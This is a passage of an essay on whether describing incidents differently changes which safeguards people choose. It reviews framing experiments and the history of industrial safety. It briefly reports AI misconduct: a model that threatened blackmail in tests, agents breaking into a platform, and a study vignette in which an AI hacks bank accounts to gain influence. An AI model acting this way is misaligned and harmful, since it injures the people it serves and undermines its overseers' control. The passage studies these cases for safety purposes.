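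In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues gave 62 undergraduates the same story and randomly assigned them to three groups, which made it unlikely that one group started out with a much lower opinion of workers than another. One group completed a sentence beginning "If only the worker", another completed one beginning "If only the assembly line", and a third had no sentence to complete. Everyone then rated how willing they were to retrain the workers and to redesign the line. The share who favored retraining over redesign was 24% in the "worker" group, 12% in the group with no prompt, and 9% in the "assembly line" group.

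This is better evidence that the thought affected the remedy, but the effect was modest. All three groups favored redesign on average. Each group had about 20 people, so the gap between 24% and 9% is roughly three people, although the researchers did find a difference in a statistical test of the full ratings. The gap among the management students was much larger, at 56% to 13%. The two experiments measured the choice differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but people's existing beliefs may explain much of the earlier correlation.

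The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. Seventy-three students completed a sentence about retraining the workers, a sentence about redesigning the line, or no sentence, and then rated how well two "if only" statements matched their own thoughts. The assigned remedy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Morris and colleagues take this as evidence that the thought influences the remedy, not the other way around.

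That conclusion is reasonable for students who have just filled in a blank. It is much less informative about a security team that has wanted to buy approval software for two years, because such a team, unlike the students, has a stake in its remedy.

Morris and colleagues note that looking for a single "root cause" after an accident, as many industries do, resembles "if only" thinking. The questions on an incident form could have a similar effect. "What should the model have done differently?" might steer the shop's engineers toward the model, while "What should have stopped the payment?" might steer them toward the payment system. In the factory experiment, though, only 24% of those who completed a sentence about the worker went on to favor retraining, so the first question would probably not stop most engineers from seeing a better fix in the payment system.

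### Three reports of a falling tool

For *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) recruited 93 engineers, construction managers, safety advisors and other staff from three construction companies. Each person read one of three accident reports, assigned at random, and proposed three actions to prevent a similar accident.

All three reports described the same real event in London. Two mechanical fitters were working on a scaffold when one knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool off a bolt. The tool fell 16 meters and landed about 3 meters from another crew, hitting no one.

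The first report was the one the project had produced, with identifying details removed. It told the story in order and stressed what the workers had failed to do. For example, they had straps for securing their tools but left the straps in a bag. The second report analyzed the strengths and weaknesses of five parts of the work, such as the morning briefing and the equipment. The third gave each person's account word for word, even where the accounts conflicted.

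The readers proposed 298 actions altogether. Actions aimed at people, such as retraining or punishment, made up 27.55% of the proposals from readers of the first report, 8% from readers of the second and 5.15% from readers of the third. Only readers of the first report proposed punishing anyone. They made four such proposals, including "Immediate dismissal of mechanical crew". Even so, most of their proposals were aimed at the system.

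The experiment has an important confound, because the reports differed in content as well as style. The second and third contained true background information that the first did not. Learning why the fitters worked as they did might reasonably lead a reader to propose different actions, whatever the report's style. Heraghty and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that adding the background to the first report might have greatly reduced the number of actions aimed at front-line workers.

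They also argue that the difference in style naturally led to the difference in facts, because an investigator who wants one clear sequence of events will leave out conflicting opinions and background. This is a good reason for a company to care which kind of report it uses, but it doesn't help answer whether wording matters when everyone has the same facts. An AI company would be in a similar position to the construction companies if it gave its engineers only a summary of an incident, but not if it also gave them the full logs.

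The statistical test also counted each action as if it came from a different person, although each person gave about three. Someone who tends to blame workers might give three answers of that kind, which the test would count as three independent pieces of evidence. In a rough worst case, where each person's answers were all of the same type, the effective sample would be about a third as large, and the probability of getting such a difference by chance would rise from less than 0.001 to about 0.02. The result would probably still hold, but with much less certainty than the published figure suggests.

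The "system" category included physical changes to the site, changes to documents, and one-off steps such as telling staff about the accident, so a company could carry out several "system" actions without changing the scaffold.

### "Requirements" and "ideas"

Participants in the experiments on accidents recommended remedies, while those in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2019) designed a health and fitness app. They were postgraduate students with at least a year of software development experience, and they were given a list of 25 features and an hour to draw a design on paper.

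The first experiment had 42 participants at Lancaster University in the United Kingdom. Half received a list of "requirements", with items such as "The system shall measure calorie intake". The other half received the same items in the same order, but presented as "ideas", such as "The system might measure calorie intake". Two judges scored the resulting designs, shuffled and anonymized, from 1 to 5. Designs based on "requirements" averaged lower for originality (2.67 against 3.43) but higher for practicality (3.48 against 2.52).

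*Requirements fixation* (Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve, 2014) had already reported the originality result from this experiment. The 2019 paper added the practicality scores and a second experiment, with 34 students at the University of Oulu in Finland, in which one group received the "requirements" sorted into five levels of priority. That group's designs were again less original than those based on "ideas" (2.06 against 3.06) and more practical (3.12 against 1.94).

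The researchers measured the size of these effects with *Cliff's delta*. For originality, they compared every "requirements" design with every "ideas" design, then took the share of comparisons in which the "requirements" design scored higher and subtracted the share in which it scored lower. A value of 1 means the "requirements" designs always scored higher, −1 means they always scored lower, and 0 means neither group tended to score higher. In the first experiment, the value was −0.49 for originality and 0.41 for practicality. These differences are large, but the groups were small, and the margin of error for originality ran from −0.74 to −0.13. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from slight to very large.

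The two lists arguably differed in meaning, since "shall" is an instruction and "might" leaves the designer free to omit the feature. Participants treated the items as more important when the list called them requirements. If they were following a reasonable reading of their instructions, the experiment shows the effect of obligation more than of description. The second experiment also gave one group extra information, since the priority levels came from the judgments of seven of the researchers' colleagues.

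In contracts and standards, however, the difference between "shall" and "might" matters. A shop that lists a refund limit as a requirement will probably get a plain, workable limit. If it faces a new failure that no standard control would stop, it may do better to present its list as ideas for the engineers to question. Mohanani and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to safety-critical systems or to projects bound by law or fixed contracts. Those categories would include many systems where an AI agent could do serious harm.

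### Designs and effect sizes

The table lists the main comparisons. Where it gives several results, they are in the same order as the versions in the third column.

| Experiment | Participants | What differed | Same facts for everyone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one-word version | 253 adults online | "Beast" or "virus" | Yes | 71% and 54% proposed enforcement |
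| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | 1,026 adults online | "Beast", "virus" or "problem" | Yes | Enforcement scores of 1.05, 1.09 and 1.10 out of 2 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 adults online | "Beast" or "virus" | Yes | 61.0% and 53.4% chose patrols |
| Brugman and colleagues, meta-analysis | 34,783 people in 91 experiments | Metaphor or no metaphor | Varied | *d* = 0.11 |
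| Goddard and colleagues | News readers | Focus on the driver, or added context | No, where the text added context | 30% less blame for the victim with driver focus; more support for street improvements with context |
| Morris and colleagues, first experiment | 58 management students | Their own "if only" thought, about the worker or the line | Yes, but no random assignment | 56% and 13% chose retraining |
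| Morris and colleagues, randomized experiment | 62 undergraduates | Prompt about the worker, no prompt, or prompt about the line | Yes | 24%, 12% and 9% favored retraining |
| Heraghty and colleagues | 93 construction staff | Three styles of accident report | No | 27.55%, 8% and 5.15% of actions aimed at people |
| Mohanani and colleagues, first experiment | 42 postgraduates | "Requirements" or "ideas" | Yes, but the obligation differed | Cliff's delta of −0.49 for originality and 0.41 for practicality |
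| Mohanani and colleagues, second experiment | 34 postgraduates | Prioritized "requirements" or "ideas" | No, one list had priorities | Cliff's delta of −0.43 for originality and 0.46 for practicality |

The results can't all be ranked by size because they use different scales. Where randomly assigned groups read the same facts and only a word or a prompt changed, the percentages differed by 8 to 17 points, except in the largest of these experiments, which found no effect. The strongest effects on design came from changing what the designers thought they had to do. Anyone who wants to predict how engineers will react to an AI incident report should therefore check whether it changes what they know or what they are obliged to do, as well as how it describes the model.

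### Recommendations without a budget

None of these researchers measured money spent or systems built. Mohanani and colleagues came closest by measuring designs on paper, and they point out that a better design doesn't automatically lead to a better product. The construction staff wrote recommendations for an accident they had no duty to act on. Heraghty and colleagues note that people might respond differently in their own workplace, where social and political pressures apply.

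Morris and colleagues also deliberately wrote their story so that cost gave no reason to prefer a remedy aimed at the workers over one aimed at the assembly line. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of a thought, but real organizations rarely face such an even choice. A thought that changes the choices of three students out of twenty might have no effect on an organization that cannot retrain its supplier's model.

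The meta-analysis provides little evidence about whether metaphors that change opinions also change actions. Brugman and colleagues found no statistically reliable effect of metaphors on what people intended to do, and none of the 91 experiments measured political behavior. However, only ten measured intentions, and their average effect was about the same size as the effect on attitudes, so the lack of a reliable result may reflect the small number of studies.

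The participants also chose individually, usually within minutes or at most an hour. In a company, colleagues can suggest another fix when an engineer reads an incident report too narrowly. But those colleagues may all have read the same report, and its first sentence may already have limited the fixes they discuss.

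## Experiments on how AI is described

The experiments on crime, traffic and accidents suggest that wording can shift people's choice of remedy, though usually only slightly when the facts stay the same. Wording could matter more for AI because many people know little about how it works and may rely on the words they hear. Researchers have tested this by changing the name of a system, the verbs in an article about it, or the events in a story about it. Most measured trust, blame or attention, and few asked about remedies.

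### "Algorithm", "robot" or "AI"

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, studied software that makes or supports decisions, such as screening job applicants, which journalists, officials and researchers call by many names. In the first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten names, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program", and rated what it referred to without learning anything else about it. In the second, 622 people read a short story in which either a manager or software with one of six names assigned an employee a task or evaluated his work. The name affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it.

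People in the first experiment had only the name to judge by. Langer and colleagues suggest that names may influence participants especially strongly when they know little else about a system. An engineer with the refund agent's full logs knows much more about the system, so its name may influence them less.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 products, such as tutoring apps and drones, and wrote two sales pitches of under 80 words for each. One pitch used human-like language, including verbs like "know" and "decide", and the other avoided it. The 954 participants compared pairs of similar products, one with a human-like pitch and one with a plain pitch, and chose the product they trusted more. When they were thinking of their own use, they chose the product with the human-like pitch in 51% of nearly 5,000 cases, about what chance would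 produce.

The results varied by product. People preferred the human-like pitches for personal assistants in both rounds of the study. For drones, they preferred the plain pitches in the first round but not in the second, after the researchers switched to a different kind of human-like language. With eight pairs of products and several tests, a few such differences could easily arise by chance. In comments, some participants explained their choice by what the product did. One was more willing to trust AI to transport goods than to transport people.

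Trust also does not by itself determine which mitigation an organization chooses. A shop that distrusts a refund agent might add an approval step, look for a better model, or not buy the agent at all.

### The same articles with different verbs

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts. They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. They prepared two versions of each article with the same substance but different amounts of anthropomorphic language, which describes something that isn't human in human terms. For example, one version says nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other says nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Some edits replaced a human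 verb, and others turned the AI from something that acts into a tool that people use.

The researchers recruited US residents online between January and May 2026. They excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course in AI, as well as people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, and then answered more questions. The researchers randomly assigned 718 people to read one of the four matched versions and 97 to read a separate text warning of AI's dangers.

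Participants read about harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies, and ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI itself from most to least responsible. They also said whether they agreed that humans might lose control of AI, and how much they thought safety testing could achieve.

Human-like wording made almost no difference to any of these answers. On the five-point scale for loss of control, the average change in answers differed by about 0.03 points between the two wordings.

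A difference that small could mean that wording has no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, Hou and colleagues calculated *Bayes factors*, which divide the probability of the results under one hypothesis by their probability under another. For loss of control, the Bayes factor was 7.14, so the results were about seven times as likely if wording has no effect as if it has some effect. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give "no effect" a probability of about 88% (7.14 divided by 8.14). Someone who was fairly sure that wording matters should become less sure, but might still believe it.

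The figures for responsibility ranged from 6.36 to 7.32, and the figure for safety testing was 7.96. Hou and colleagues treat anything above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong, so these results are moderate evidence that wording had no effect.

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect is assumed to be. The researchers assumed that an effect would typically be about an eighth of the width of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. Their results are evidence against effects of that size, but much weaker evidence against an effect as small as the average in Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis of political metaphors, which would be roughly a tenth of a point here if people's answers typically varied by about one point.

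The evidence is weaker for language models on their own, the systems most like the refund agent. The figure for loss of control was only 1.94, and the figures for user and AI responsibility were also below 3. The study therefore leaves open whether human-like language about language models affects those views.

### What a warning changed

The warning text combined excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an article by the AI company Anthropic about tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. After reading it, people's views of AI's effect on society were 0.40 points less positive on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower. The Bayes factors in favor of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. Their views on the responsibility of users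 and developers barely changed.

The result for loss of control was inconclusive, which is odd for a text largely about that danger. This may be because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition. An early statement was that people may come to rely too much on AI, while a later one was that people may become unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the later statements were harder to accept. It fell by 0.14 points in the group that read the warning, by 0.29 and 0.41 points in the two groups that read about language models, and by 0.69 and 0.75 points in the two that read about recommendation systems.

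The warning may have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been. The subject of the text also seems to have mattered more than its verbs. But Hou and colleagues tested only whether the warning group's own average changed, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

The experiment took place in one sitting, so it could not measure the effect of years of reading about AI that "thinks" and "lies." Nearly nine in ten participants had already used a chatbot, and most had presumably seen AI described in human terms many times, so the experiment tested only the effect of reading a little more of this language. Hou and colleagues accept that effects could build up over time, and that even small ones could matter across a large population.

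The study's design limits its evidence about mitigations in two ways. It excluded people with computing training, which was sensible for a study of the public, but engineers might respond differently. It also treated "developer or deployer" as a single answer, so the rankings cannot show whether people would hold the shop or the AI laboratory responsible for a bad refund.

The matched texts also explained how AI works and did not describe a failure. Changing "produce" to "craft" is a much milder edit than adding an accusation, such as writing that an agent "deceived" its users or calling agents "rogue". Some press coverage used "rogue" after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

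### Changing what the AI did

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the events themselves. People in the United Kingdom and the United States read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking the accounts. In another, the user tells the AI only to make money, and the AI chooses to do it by hacking. In a third, the AI also chooses the goal of making money, because it has worked out that money would give it more influence over society. Just over 50 people read each version and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI had each caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

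| Version of the story | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 82 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 48 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

These large gaps aren't framing effects, because people were responding sensibly to different facts. A user who orders a theft is a thief, while one who asks for money and gets it through a theft may only have been careless. The accident reports that Heraghty and colleagues showed to construction staff also differed in their facts, though less drastically.

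Changing "the agent decided to pay" to "the agent paid" in a report on the refund loss would give readers no new information, and the experiment by Hou and colleagues gives little reason to expect them to react differently. But if the report left out that the shop had set no payment limit, readers would lose the fact that points most directly to a fix in the payment system, even if every remaining sentence were true.

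Giving the AI its own goal made little difference once it was choosing the means. Who carried out the theft mattered more. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person for money and the person chose to hack the accounts, the person scored above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30.

Another experiment added a developer to the story, who had either found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, or skipped the tests. People judged the developer to be a major cause in both versions. They rated the user as less of a cause than people had in the earlier experiment, where the story didn't mention a developer. Ratings of the AI were about the same. An incident report that never mentions the supplier may therefore make the user look worse, even if everything in it is true.

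The experiment that came closest to changing only the description divided the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, people rated the tool as more of a cause than the model (78.4 against 68.7). Many operator controls, such as permissions and payment limits, apply to an agent's tools. If people look for remedies where they see causes, a report that separates the model from its tools might lead them toward limits on the tools. This is only a guess, because Carro and Lagnado measured cause and blame and didn't ask about remedies.

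Participants rated the user 25.0 as a cause in the divided version and 50.9 in the undivided one, although the user made the same request in both. Some of that drop may come from differences between the two groups of participants. Carro and Lagnado recruited them at different stages of the project, and the average age was about 45 in the later experiment and 38 in the earlier one.

### Emails to state legislators

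Unlike most of these participants, US state legislators have power over how people build or regulate AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan think tank to send each of about 7,300 legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, and others gave expert information with a fact sheet. Some stressed economic and geopolitical competition, and others stressed social and ethical effects. A comparison group received only basic information about the think tank. All the emails invited the legislator to a webinar on AI.

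The researchers counted clicks on the story or fact sheet, clicks to register for the webinar, and attendance. Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than the comparison group. Expert information worked equally well, and so did the economic and ethical themes. Legislators from states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage.

Schiff and Schiff emailed legislators and measured their attention, comparing stories with expert information and economic themes with ethical ones. This is better evidence than a survey answer, since the legislators were at work and didn't have to click on anything, but a legislator can attend a webinar and then support any measure or none. The emails also differed in their facts, not just in how they described them. One told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Sending two versions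 of that story, one blaming a fault in the software and the other blaming the police for not checking its answer, would have come close to testing whether the description affects the remedy.

### Messages for the public

Campaigners also test which messages about AI appeal to people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, messages about children also did well, and messages about human extinction ranked last.

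This result need not conflict with the strong effect of the warning text, because the two studies measured different things. Hou and colleagues measured how several pages of alarming material changed people's views, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured which short messages people preferred. A message about extinction could frighten people and still appeal to them less than one about jobs. Appeal is at best a form of concern. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public and treat appeal as a sign of who might sign a petition, but they didn't count signatures or ask which safeguards people wanted.

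FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) bases its advice to advocates partly on three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults. The experiments date from July 2022 to March 2023, so many participants answered before most people had used a chatbot. Explaining that people select the data, write the programs and interpret the results made readers less likely to think AI works without humans. In focus groups, people who read that AI finds patterns in data but isn't conscious began to talk about it as a technology humans can control.

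These results fit the weak effect of verbs, because an explanation gives people information as well as different words. They also partly reflect reading comprehension, since participants had just read the answer.

The FrameWorks Institute also warns that saying AI isn't conscious may calm fears of a takeover but give the false impression that AI is objective. Its researchers found that people who already see AI as objective tend to blame its users, and to think more about stopping "bad actors" than about regulating the industry. Describing AI as a mere tool may therefore not always lead people to better controls around it.

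Two of the messages came close to contrasting the model with its use. One said that biased data causes harmful results and called for stricter rules on training data. The other added that people can misuse even a well-made system, and also called for rules on what AI can be used for. But each message named its own remedy, so people who supported that remedy may simply have been agreeing with the message. In the round that tested these messages, FrameWorks Institute also asked about support for ten specific policies, including audits of training data, yearly checks for bias, and a duty to fix problems that arise in use. None was about limited permissions, human approval or a shut-off, so the answers could not show a shift toward those controls.

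The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) did ask about such controls. In its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release. People could support both, so the figures don't show which they would prioritize. The off-switch question also didn't specify a mechanism, which could range from withdrawing access to a model to cutting power to a data center.

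One question made voters choose between two options. The first required companies to build guardrails into their most advanced models to prevent uses such as making biological weapons, and the second left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Voters preferred the guardrails by 78% to 8%. The second option contained no safeguards, so the result doesn't show that voters prefer changing the model over controlling how people run it.

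Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The AI Policy Institute presents this as a sign that support holds when the wording changes. The results do show broad support, but the questions described different policies, so the range cannot be read as the effect of wording. For instance, national-security testing got 59%, and mandatory standards got 78% when the alternative was no regulation.

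A more revealing comparison used the same wording for one proposal but changed the alternative. A ban on local data centers had 57% support when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and 38% when it was data centers with guardrails. Support for the ban depended on which alternative voters heard, which fits Entman's point about what a frame leaves out.

### An experiment with engineers

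None of these studies tested how engineers, buyers or regulators choose between changing a model and putting controls around it. The closest evidence comes from legislators' clicks on links and from voters who had no budget to spend.

A direct test would vary only the opening sentence of the refund agent's incident report, but finding enough engineers would be difficult. In earlier experiments where changing only a word or a prompt had an effect, the differences ranged from 8 to 17 percentage points. If half of one group chose to retrain the model, the test would need about 130 engineers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 17-point difference, and about 600 per group for an 8-point difference.

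The experiment might also need to cover more than one kind of AI system. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that officials' approval of AI varied widely with its use, and engineers' choice of safeguards might vary in the same way. A large AI company could run the experiment more cheaply on its own staff by varying the first line of its internal incident reports and recording which fixes the engineers then built.

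## How industrial safety moved from blaming workers to redesigning machines

The experiments on accidents and AI changed the wording while keeping the facts the same, but they ended before anyone built anything. The history of industrial safety lacks that control, but its records show what people built and sometimes how many people still got hurt. During the twentieth century, people who had blamed accidents on careless workers, pilots and drivers began to redesign the machines. The dates of those redesigns help test whether better words produced better safeguards, because a new description cannot have caused a redesign that came before it.

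### Machine guards and the price of an accident

Before the Second World War, the Oxford psychologist Vernon studied 50,000 injuries and concluded that they came mainly from "carelessness and lack of attention of the workers". As Dekker recounts in *Employees*, "the human factor" then meant the physical, mental or moral defects that supposedly made certain people prone to accidents. An employer who believed this would have had good reason to discipline workers and little reason to alter a machine.

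American companies began putting guards on machines in the 1910s, when blaming workers for accidents was still respectable. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* attributes the change mostly to money. Around 1900, courts usually rejected an injured worker's claim if the worker had accepted the risk, been partly at fault, or been hurt by a fellow employee. Only about half of fatal accidents led to any payment, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

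New laws then made accidents expensive for employers. After Congress passed a liability law for interstate railroads in 1908, the cost to a railroad of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. New York passed the first state workers' compensation law in 1910, and 44 states passed such laws between 1911 and 1921. Under these laws, injured workers were paid at a fixed rate without having to prove that the employer was negligent. Large companies responded by guarding machines, hiring safety engineers and requiring safety glasses. In the steel industry, deaths per million hours worked fell from 0.40 in 1910–1913 to 0.13 in 1937–1939, and injuries fell from 44.1 to 11.7.

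The laws don't fully explain those figures. Aldrich notes that fewer workers were new to their jobs, and that electric power replaced some dangerous ways of driving machinery. The laws also changed the official description of an accident, because a claim no longer depended on who was at fault. The new wording might have had some effect of its own.

Evidence from small companies suggests that the cost of accidents mattered more than the legal language. Small companies came under the same laws as large ones, but they paid essentially the same insurance premium however many accidents they had, so a machine guard saved them little. Aldrich finds that the laws had little effect on them. The comparison is imperfect because small companies also had fewer engineers.

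Weak laws had achieved less. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, dates state safety regulation of mines and factories from 1869, and Aldrich describes most of the early commissions as ineffectual. The railroads did better with automatic couplers, which spared workers from stepping between moving cars to join them. The couplers and new air brakes also raised productivity, and the railroads began installing them several years before Congress made them compulsory in 1893. Coupling accidents killed 1.73 of every thousand train crew members in 1889 and 0.78 in 1901.

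### "Pilot error" in the cockpit

In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist, joined the medical laboratory of the US Army Air Forces and looked into why so many B-17 bombers crashed on landing. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) reports that he found the landing gear switch was identical to the switch beside it, which controlled the flaps, the wing surfaces that help an aircraft fly slowly. Pilots used the two switches one after the other, and in the rush of landing some retracted the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps.

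When pilots confused the landing-gear and flap controls, "pilot error" was a true description, and it pointed to more training. Chapanis instead attached a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear control and a wedge to the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. According to UX Magazine's *Pilot Error, Chapanis and the Shape of Things to Come*, manufacturing constraints made it impossible to move the controls further apart on existing aircraft. The fix was cheap and suited aircraft already in service.

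Larger studies came after the war. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) reports that the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones used interviews and written reports to study 460 errors that pilots made with aircraft controls. In their 1947 report, they put "pilot errors" in quotation marks. Practically all pilots, however skilled or experienced, said they sometimes made such mistakes.

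That finding mattered for choosing a remedy. The air force could train poor pilots better or stop them from flying, but more training would probably achieve little if excellent pilots also confused the controls. The pilots described mistakes from memory, though, so the study could not establish how often each kind of mistake caused a crash.

A companion study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), collected 270 errors in reading instruments. Its stated purpose was to find instrument designs that would reduce accidents. The researchers were therefore already looking for design faults when they asked pilots to describe their errors, and investigators concerned with discipline would probably have asked different questions. The researchers' view of the problem may have helped produce the evidence, even if no official change of vocabulary did.

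The new terms came after the new controls. Chapanis modified the B-17 before Fitts and Jones published their paper putting "pilot error" in quotation marks, and Read and colleagues cite a 1977 source for the phrase "system-induced error". The air force was also losing aircraft and crews, which gave it its own reasons to listen.

Read and colleagues write that these errors "virtually disappeared" as a result of the work, but they give no figures. Conventional aircraft still have controls that pilots can distinguish by touch as standard, which is good evidence that the industry found them useful but doesn't show how many crashes they prevented.

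### From the careless driver to the crashworthy car

US road-safety campaigns in the first half of the twentieth century focused on drivers, whom campaigners called "the nut behind the wheel". The usual remedies were driver education and police enforcement, along with better roads.

Some of the evidence for a different approach came from Hugh DeHaven's 1942 study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet from buildings. DeHaven, who had survived an air crash while training as a pilot in the First World War, concluded that the body can withstand very large forces if they are spread over enough time and area. In a car crash, the people inside keep moving after the car stops and then hit the steering column or the dashboard, which engineers came to call the "second collision". Even if a driver's carelessness causes the first collision, the car's design affects how badly the second one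 injures people.

William Haddon, a public health physician for New York State, extended this reasoning. He studied crash injuries much as epidemiologists study a disease, and later arranged the possible remedies in a grid. One side lists the times before, during and after a crash, and the other lists the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. Driver training fills only one box, while a padded dashboard belongs in another and a fast ambulance in a third.

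In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car makers of neglecting safer designs they knew about. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologized at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. William Haddon became the first head of the agency that enforced the act. The first standards applied to cars built from January 1968 and covered features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse on impact.

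Of the historical cases, this is the one in which a new description most plausibly led the change. Nader's account of the dangerous car reached the public before the federal law passed, and the law came before much of the redesign. However, DeHaven's evidence was more than twenty years old by then, several states already required seat belts, and manufacturers had made front belts standard for the 1964 model year. There was also the scandal over the detectives, and nobody can say how the bill would have fared in Congress without it.

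In 1968 a federal appeals court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* that a manufacturer could be liable for injuries that a car's design made worse, even if the design did not cause the crash. This "crashworthiness" doctrine gave manufacturers another reason to improve their designs, but it cannot explain the 1966 act, which came first.

Traffic deaths per 100 million miles traveled fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to 1.1 in 2019. They had already fallen from about 24 in 1921 to the 1966 level while campaigns blamed drivers. Better roads and medical care contributed in both periods. The federal road-safety agency later estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

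A seat belt works only if people wear it, and in the early 1980s about one American in seven did. States began requiring people to buckle up in 1984, and about nine in ten now do. The most successful safety change to the car therefore also required people to change their behavior.

The campaign to say "crash" instead of "accident" came mostly after cars had changed. Haddon had disliked "accident" because it suggests bad luck, but the federal agency did not launch its campaign against the word until 1997. In 2016 the Associated Press advised journalists to avoid "accident" where someone alleges or proves negligence. US pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,500 in 2022. Larger vehicles and other changes may explain that rise, so it doesn't prove that the new word failed, but the totals show no sign that it helped. Blame is much easier to change than a street, and experiments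 did find that the focus of a crash news story affects how readers assign it.

### Chernobyl's two explanations

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986 allows a closer check on timing, because the same expert group explained it twice. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Its 1986 report, INSAG-1, stressed the staff's rule violations, while the 1992 revision, INSAG-7, put more emphasis on the reactor's design.

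INSAG's first report on the Chernobyl accident relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the chemist Valery Legasov acknowledged that the reactor's design had weaknesses but said only flagrant rule violations could have turned them into a disaster. INSAG found this explanation plausible. In 1987, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years each.

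Two features of the design made the reactor especially dangerous. The first was its response to steam. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction, and steam absorbs far fewer. In this type of reactor, called the RBMK, more steam could therefore speed up the reaction, producing more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a "void" being a steam bubble.

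The second was the control rods, which staff lower into the reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below it. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there sped up. So an emergency shutdown could begin by increasing the power in part of the core. The rods also took 18 seconds to go in fully.

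On the night of the accident, the staff were testing an emergency electricity supply. They could not reach the planned power of 700 megawatts, so they went ahead at 200 with almost all the rods raised. According to the best current explanation, lowering the rods then helped to destroy the reactor.

INSAG's revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), withdrew several of the accusations against the staff. No rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and no document had forbidden using all eight main pumps at once. The chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system, and normal procedures required the staff to disable one of the automatic shutdowns at low power. But INSAG still called critical actions by the staff "most ill judged" and criticized the staff for changing the test on the spot.

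The revision also reprinted a 1991 report by a Soviet commission, which cited a psychological comparison that found the Chernobyl staff no better or worse than staff at other nuclear plants. As with the bomber pilots, this finding makes it less likely that replacing the people would have been enough.

#### Engineers modified the reactors first

Most of the reactor modifications came before the 1992 revision. According to the Soviet commission, the government had received reports of some of the design defects by early June 1986, but the papers that Soviet experts took to Vienna left them out. Those papers did include remedies, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* listed changes planned for 21 similar reactors, including more and longer control rods and better automatic shutdown systems.

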